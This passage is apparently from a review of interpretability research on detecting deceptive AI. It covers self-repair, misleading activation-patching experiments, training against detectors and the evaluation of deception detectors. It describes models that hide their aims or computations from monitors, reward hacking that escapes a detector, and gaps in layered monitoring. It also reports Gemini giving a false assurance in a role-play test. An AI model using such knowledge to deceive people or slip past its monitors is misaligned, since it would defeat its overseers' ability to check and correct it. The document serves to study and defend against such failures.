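Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does B alone, so there are two equally simple circuits. A stricter test is to switch off each part in the real network. If A were the whole circuit, switching it off would make the output fail, but B still produces the right output. The same test rules out B alone, leaving only the explanation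 that includes both parts.

It is less clear how serious the problem is in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, very different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were interchangeable, so choosing one over another may not matter much. The alternatives in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

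Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that explanations don't need to be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An explanation that predicts and controls a model's behaviour may be good enough for the near-term goal. The long-term goal requires more than agreement on the tested inputs, because two circuits can match on all of them and still differ on an input that triggers a disaster.

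Compact proofs avoid this difficulty. Different explanations may lead to different proofs, but each valid proof accounts for the whole network, including the parts its explanation leaves out, so its guarantee holds whichever explanation inspired it. Heuristic estimates are less secure because a new argument could change them.

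## Whether the methods hold when a system adapts to them

An interpretability method can be wrong about a network for several reasons. How a network processes information can accidentally mislead even careful researchers. Training can change a network until a detector stops responding to it. A capable model might also hide its aims on purpose. The long-term goal mostly concerns deliberate hiding, but researchers have much better evidence about accidental failures.

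### Parts that compensate

Disabling part of a network is an unreliable way to measure how much that part matters, because other parts can compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop.

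In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Disabling the three name movers changed the correct name's lead over the other name by only 11%, because eight backup heads took over. Disabling both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's importance twice, with the three main heads working and with them disabled, and looked for heads whose importance grew. This method ranked a real backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. But researchers have to know which parts to disable. When they disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. Gong and colleagues also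 proved that a completely inactive backup can look identical to a useless part if researchers score the parts one at a time in the intact network.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, although it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to a step just before the output, where the model divides its activations by their overall size. Disabling a head often reduces that size, so the remaining activations are scaled up. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. Without the head, the score should be 14.5. If the smaller divisor raises every score by 2%, the score is 14.79, and the head seems to have contributed only 0.21.

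Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that components that seem to act as backups are often active all along. Suppose one neuron adds 5 points to the answer "true", and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of what the first adds, leaving a total of 3. Disabling the first neuron removes both the 5 points and the 2-point subtraction, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5, and the later neuron seems to have made up for part of the loss.

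To test this, they gradually varied the main signal in four models while the models judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. They chose parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these shares may not hold more widely. If the explanation is right, though, researchers could find much of the compensation before disabling anything.

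Compensation also occurs when no part is disabled. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in a model after researchers deliberately stored the weights of some heads at low precision.

### Experiments that seem to confirm a false explanation

Experiments that change a network's activations or weights can also mislead. In an example Nanda described to Wiblin, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact. But the model also answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Nanda thinks that such an edit can leave the old fact in place and override it.

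Other experiments copy part of an activation from one input to another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and is (1, 0) for "Mary" and (−1, 0) for "John". The first number has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but would affect the output if it changed.

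Copying either number from the Mary activation into the John activation leaves the output unchanged. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because the right-hand number is now 1, so the network appears to store the name along the diagonal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers dispute whether this explains the case that first prompted the idea. The paper studies a related puzzle, which arises when researchers train a program to find the part of an activation that carries a concept. Copying that part often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the part moved the answer three times as far, so the rest of the activation must push the answer back. Most of the excess arose because training rewarded the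 program for larger effects. It largely disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead rewarded the program for matching the effect of the whole activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced an even clearer false confirmation in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They trained a flexible translation between the activations of untrained language models, whose weights were random, and the steps of an algorithm for the Mary and John task. When they changed the activations according to this translation, the output matched the algorithm's prediction 100% of the time. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. Allowing only simple, linear translations avoids the problem but could miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way.

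Researchers can guard against these errors by running the same test on a random network or by comparing the result with the effect of copying the whole activation. These controls work well when the network stays the same between tests, but training changes the network.

### Training against a detector

For example, a coding model might earn 10 points for passing a set of tests and lose 5 if a detector catches it cheating. If honest work passes 60% of the time and cheating always passes, honest work averages 6 points, detected cheating earns 5, and undetected cheating earns 10. The penalty makes honest work score higher than detected cheating, but if training ever produces cheating that the detector misses, the rewards will favour it.

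Researchers have found in experiments that detectors can become less reliable when a system adapts to them. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes an older warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

A milder version of the problem arises even if developers use the detector only to choose between finished models. In *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp*, a software engineer from outside the field worries that developers will reject models with visible faults until only invisible faults are left. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and a detector catches 18 of them. Discarding those 18 leaves 82 models, 2 of them faulty, so the chance of picking a faulty model falls from 20% to about 2%. But running the same detector again would not find the remaining two.

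Google DeepMind's interpretability team still wants to use internal signals in training, because training determines most of a model's safety properties. The team sees the most promise in problems that better data can't easily fix, such as a model that behaves well only during training. It gives two example methods. One removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations while the model learns a new task, so that it can't rely on the concept. The other adds the unwanted concept during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. Developers then stop adding the concept when they deploy the model.

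Neither method rewards the model for a clean reading, but the team accepts that enough training pressure will break any such method. It is most hopeful about gentle pressure that moves a model from one solution to another, because at some point the better solution becomes easier to learn than a way around the obstacle. In the coding example, the model would learn to do honest work before it learned to cheat in ways the detector missed. The team also says any such method must be compared with simply improving the training data, which is often very effective.

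The opposing view is that developers should keep at least some tools out of training, so that they have an independent way to check the result. Amodei's plan is to scan a model, train away its faults and scan it again. If both scans used the same tool, the second would be weaker evidence that the training had worked than a scan with a tool that played no part in it.

Holding a tool back also has limits. A second probe for the same direction in the activations would probably fail when the first does. And if developers retrain the model each time the reserved tool finds a fault, they gradually select for models that pass it. A developer might therefore need several reserved tools and a rule about how often to use each. The two positions are compatible if the developer has enough tools that work in different ways, but it isn't clear that anyone does yet.

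### A model that hides its aims

Nanda's essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* considers models that understand they are being examined, which isn't necessary for self-repair or for training against a detector. Such a model might learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools can't read them, though Nanda thinks this may be harder than faking its outputs.

He makes this forecast without much confidence, and he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers could achieve before superintelligence arrives. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe.

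A model that would seize power if it could might also have no deceptive plans for researchers to detect, because it may never have thought about seizing power. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no reason to plan for being in a jungle. The model might behave well simply because pleasing its overseers is usually a good way to gain influence.

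One commenter on Nanda's essay said that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Nanda answered that today's tools can carry unexplained information inside parts that seem explained, and that many parts that make sense individually might combine in unexpected ways. He was more worried about whether anyone could understand that much of a model. Another commenter estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20–50% of the very small parts of models that they cover.

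A different reply is that a model's internals may be more trustworthy than its outputs because developers put less training pressure on them. Companies train a chatbot's answers heavily to make it seem friendly, so the answers may reveal little about what it would do. Questioning works well in some experimental models, but their answers have had much less of this training. This is a good argument for white-box methods, but it weakens as developers train more on internal signals.

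Some commenters compared the problem to chess, where a person can beat a much stronger program that starts without its queen. They suggested that safeguards might give people a similar advantage over a superintelligence. Others pointed to a version of the program Leela trained to play without its queen, which reportedly plays at a rating of 2,000 to 2,700, beyond most players. An opponent that has learned to cope with a disadvantage is much harder to beat than one facing it for the first time. A future model may likewise have read about the tools developers use.

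### Testing a deception detector without known deception

To find out whether a deception detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack such examples. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

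Much misleading behaviour doesn't require any idea of what the listener believes. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary what the listener seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

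Role-play makes it harder to label deception. In one honesty test, a model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that there had not, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When the researchers asked it who would most likely write prompts like these, it often named people who work on AI or AI safety. Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

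A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When Gemini was told in its prompt that it was Qwen, it was very hard to get the model to say otherwise. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini might call this a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed the model's beliefs about itself.

They examine several ways around these problems and find that each helps only partly:

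- **Labels from written reasoning.** If a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is clear. But a detector fitted to such cases may catch only explicit admissions.
- **Planted beliefs.** Researchers can train a model to hold a false belief and deny it. If the denial is convincing, they have trouble confirming that the belief is there.
- **Real behaviour.** An agent's actions can contradict its statements, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. But real cases have many other possible explanations, including confusion.

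A detector fitted to simple lies might still work on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. But nobody could show that it did without real examples of strategic lies, and developers would want that evidence before pausing a release because of a warning. A few examples wouldn't be enough to show high reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one case in 1,000, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent cases without a miss.

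Deception may also have no common internal sign. A chess program can often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without representing that tactic internally, since each move may just come from its search for good moves. If deception arises in a similar way, a detector fitted to some deceptive acts may not recognise others. Black-box methods have the same labelling problem, since a researcher who asks a model "did you just lie?" also needs known lies to test how well the question works.

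### What imperfect tools can add

Nanda's answer is to layer safeguards, an approach he calls the "Swiss cheese" model because each layer has holes in different places. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If half of each monitor's misses instead come from a shared blind spot covering 5% of harmful actions, and the rest are independent, about 5.3% get past both. A monitor that reads activations is therefore a useful addition to one that reads written reasoning, even if it is less accurate, as long as it fails on different cases.

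Nanda suggests running a cheap probe on everything and calling a more expensive monitor only when the probe flags something. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the expensive monitor never checks what the probe misses. If each misses 10% of the harmful actions it checks, the pair misses 19%, compared with 1% if both check everything and their misses are independent. The developer can compensate by setting the probe to flag far more cases, which costs more.

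Imperfect tools can also help to explain a single incident. Google DeepMind's team would rather gather evidence that a model schemed on one occasion than try to prove that it never schemes. Investigators can combine readings of the model's internals with evidence from its actions and from changes to the prompt, and they can succeed without a complete account of the model. A commenter on Nanda's essay doubts that internal evidence alone would convince other people that a model was deceptive, which is another reason to include behavioural evidence.

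Researchers who want a complete account of a network think it could work better than layering. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that deep understanding may be harder to evade than a single signal, even if developers train against both equally. A model can evade a probe by changing how it represents one property. If researchers could explain everything else in the network, they would notice a hidden mechanism because it would be the only part left unexplained. Current explanations have so many gaps that one more would not attract attention. Another commenter warns that a model might, in the worst case, encrypt its thoughts. Researchers might then find the unexplained part but be unable to read it.

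### Which experiments would be informative

*Interpretability*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists open questions about lie detection. The table pairs five of these questions with experiments that could help answer them.

| Open question | Experiment | Discouraging result |
|---|---|---|
| Does all deception use a shared mechanism? | Fit a detector to some kinds of deception and test it on others | A clear case of deception without the mechanism |
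| Do detectors become less effective when models train against them? | Compare the detector's readings with a separate measure of behaviour before and after training | Better readings but the same behaviour |
| Does a detector read the intent to deceive, or something related? | Compare lies with honest mistakes and with accurate reports of another person's false belief | Similar readings for all three |
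| Do detectors work on more capable models? | Develop the method on weaker models, then test it on stronger ones without further adjustment | More misses as ability increases |
| Do several detectors work better than one? | Check whether they miss the same cases | Heavily overlapping misses |

Comparing lies with honest mistakes is especially useful because it doesn't require strategic deception. If a detector can't tell a lie from a mistake in a current model, there is little point in testing it on anything harder. The experiment on shared mechanisms could refute the idea with a single clear exception, but no number of successes would rule out the possibility that a future model might deceive in some other way.

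AISI also proposes combining interrogation with activation monitoring. A specific question, such as whether the model altered a file, focuses attention on one claim, and the model's activations might reveal a lie even if its answer is convincing. Researchers could test this by having a model take a known action and then comparing three detectors: one using only the model's answer, one using only its activations from the original task, and one using its activations while it answers.

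AISI also asks whether better deception is easier or harder to detect. Training a model to keep a secret might leave stronger traces in its activations, which would help white-box methods as black-box methods became less useful. AuditBench found little evidence of this, but it compared only two levels of training not to confess. A more direct experiment would keep the secret the same, increase the secrecy training in small steps, and measure at each step how well each method reveals the secret when used without an agent.
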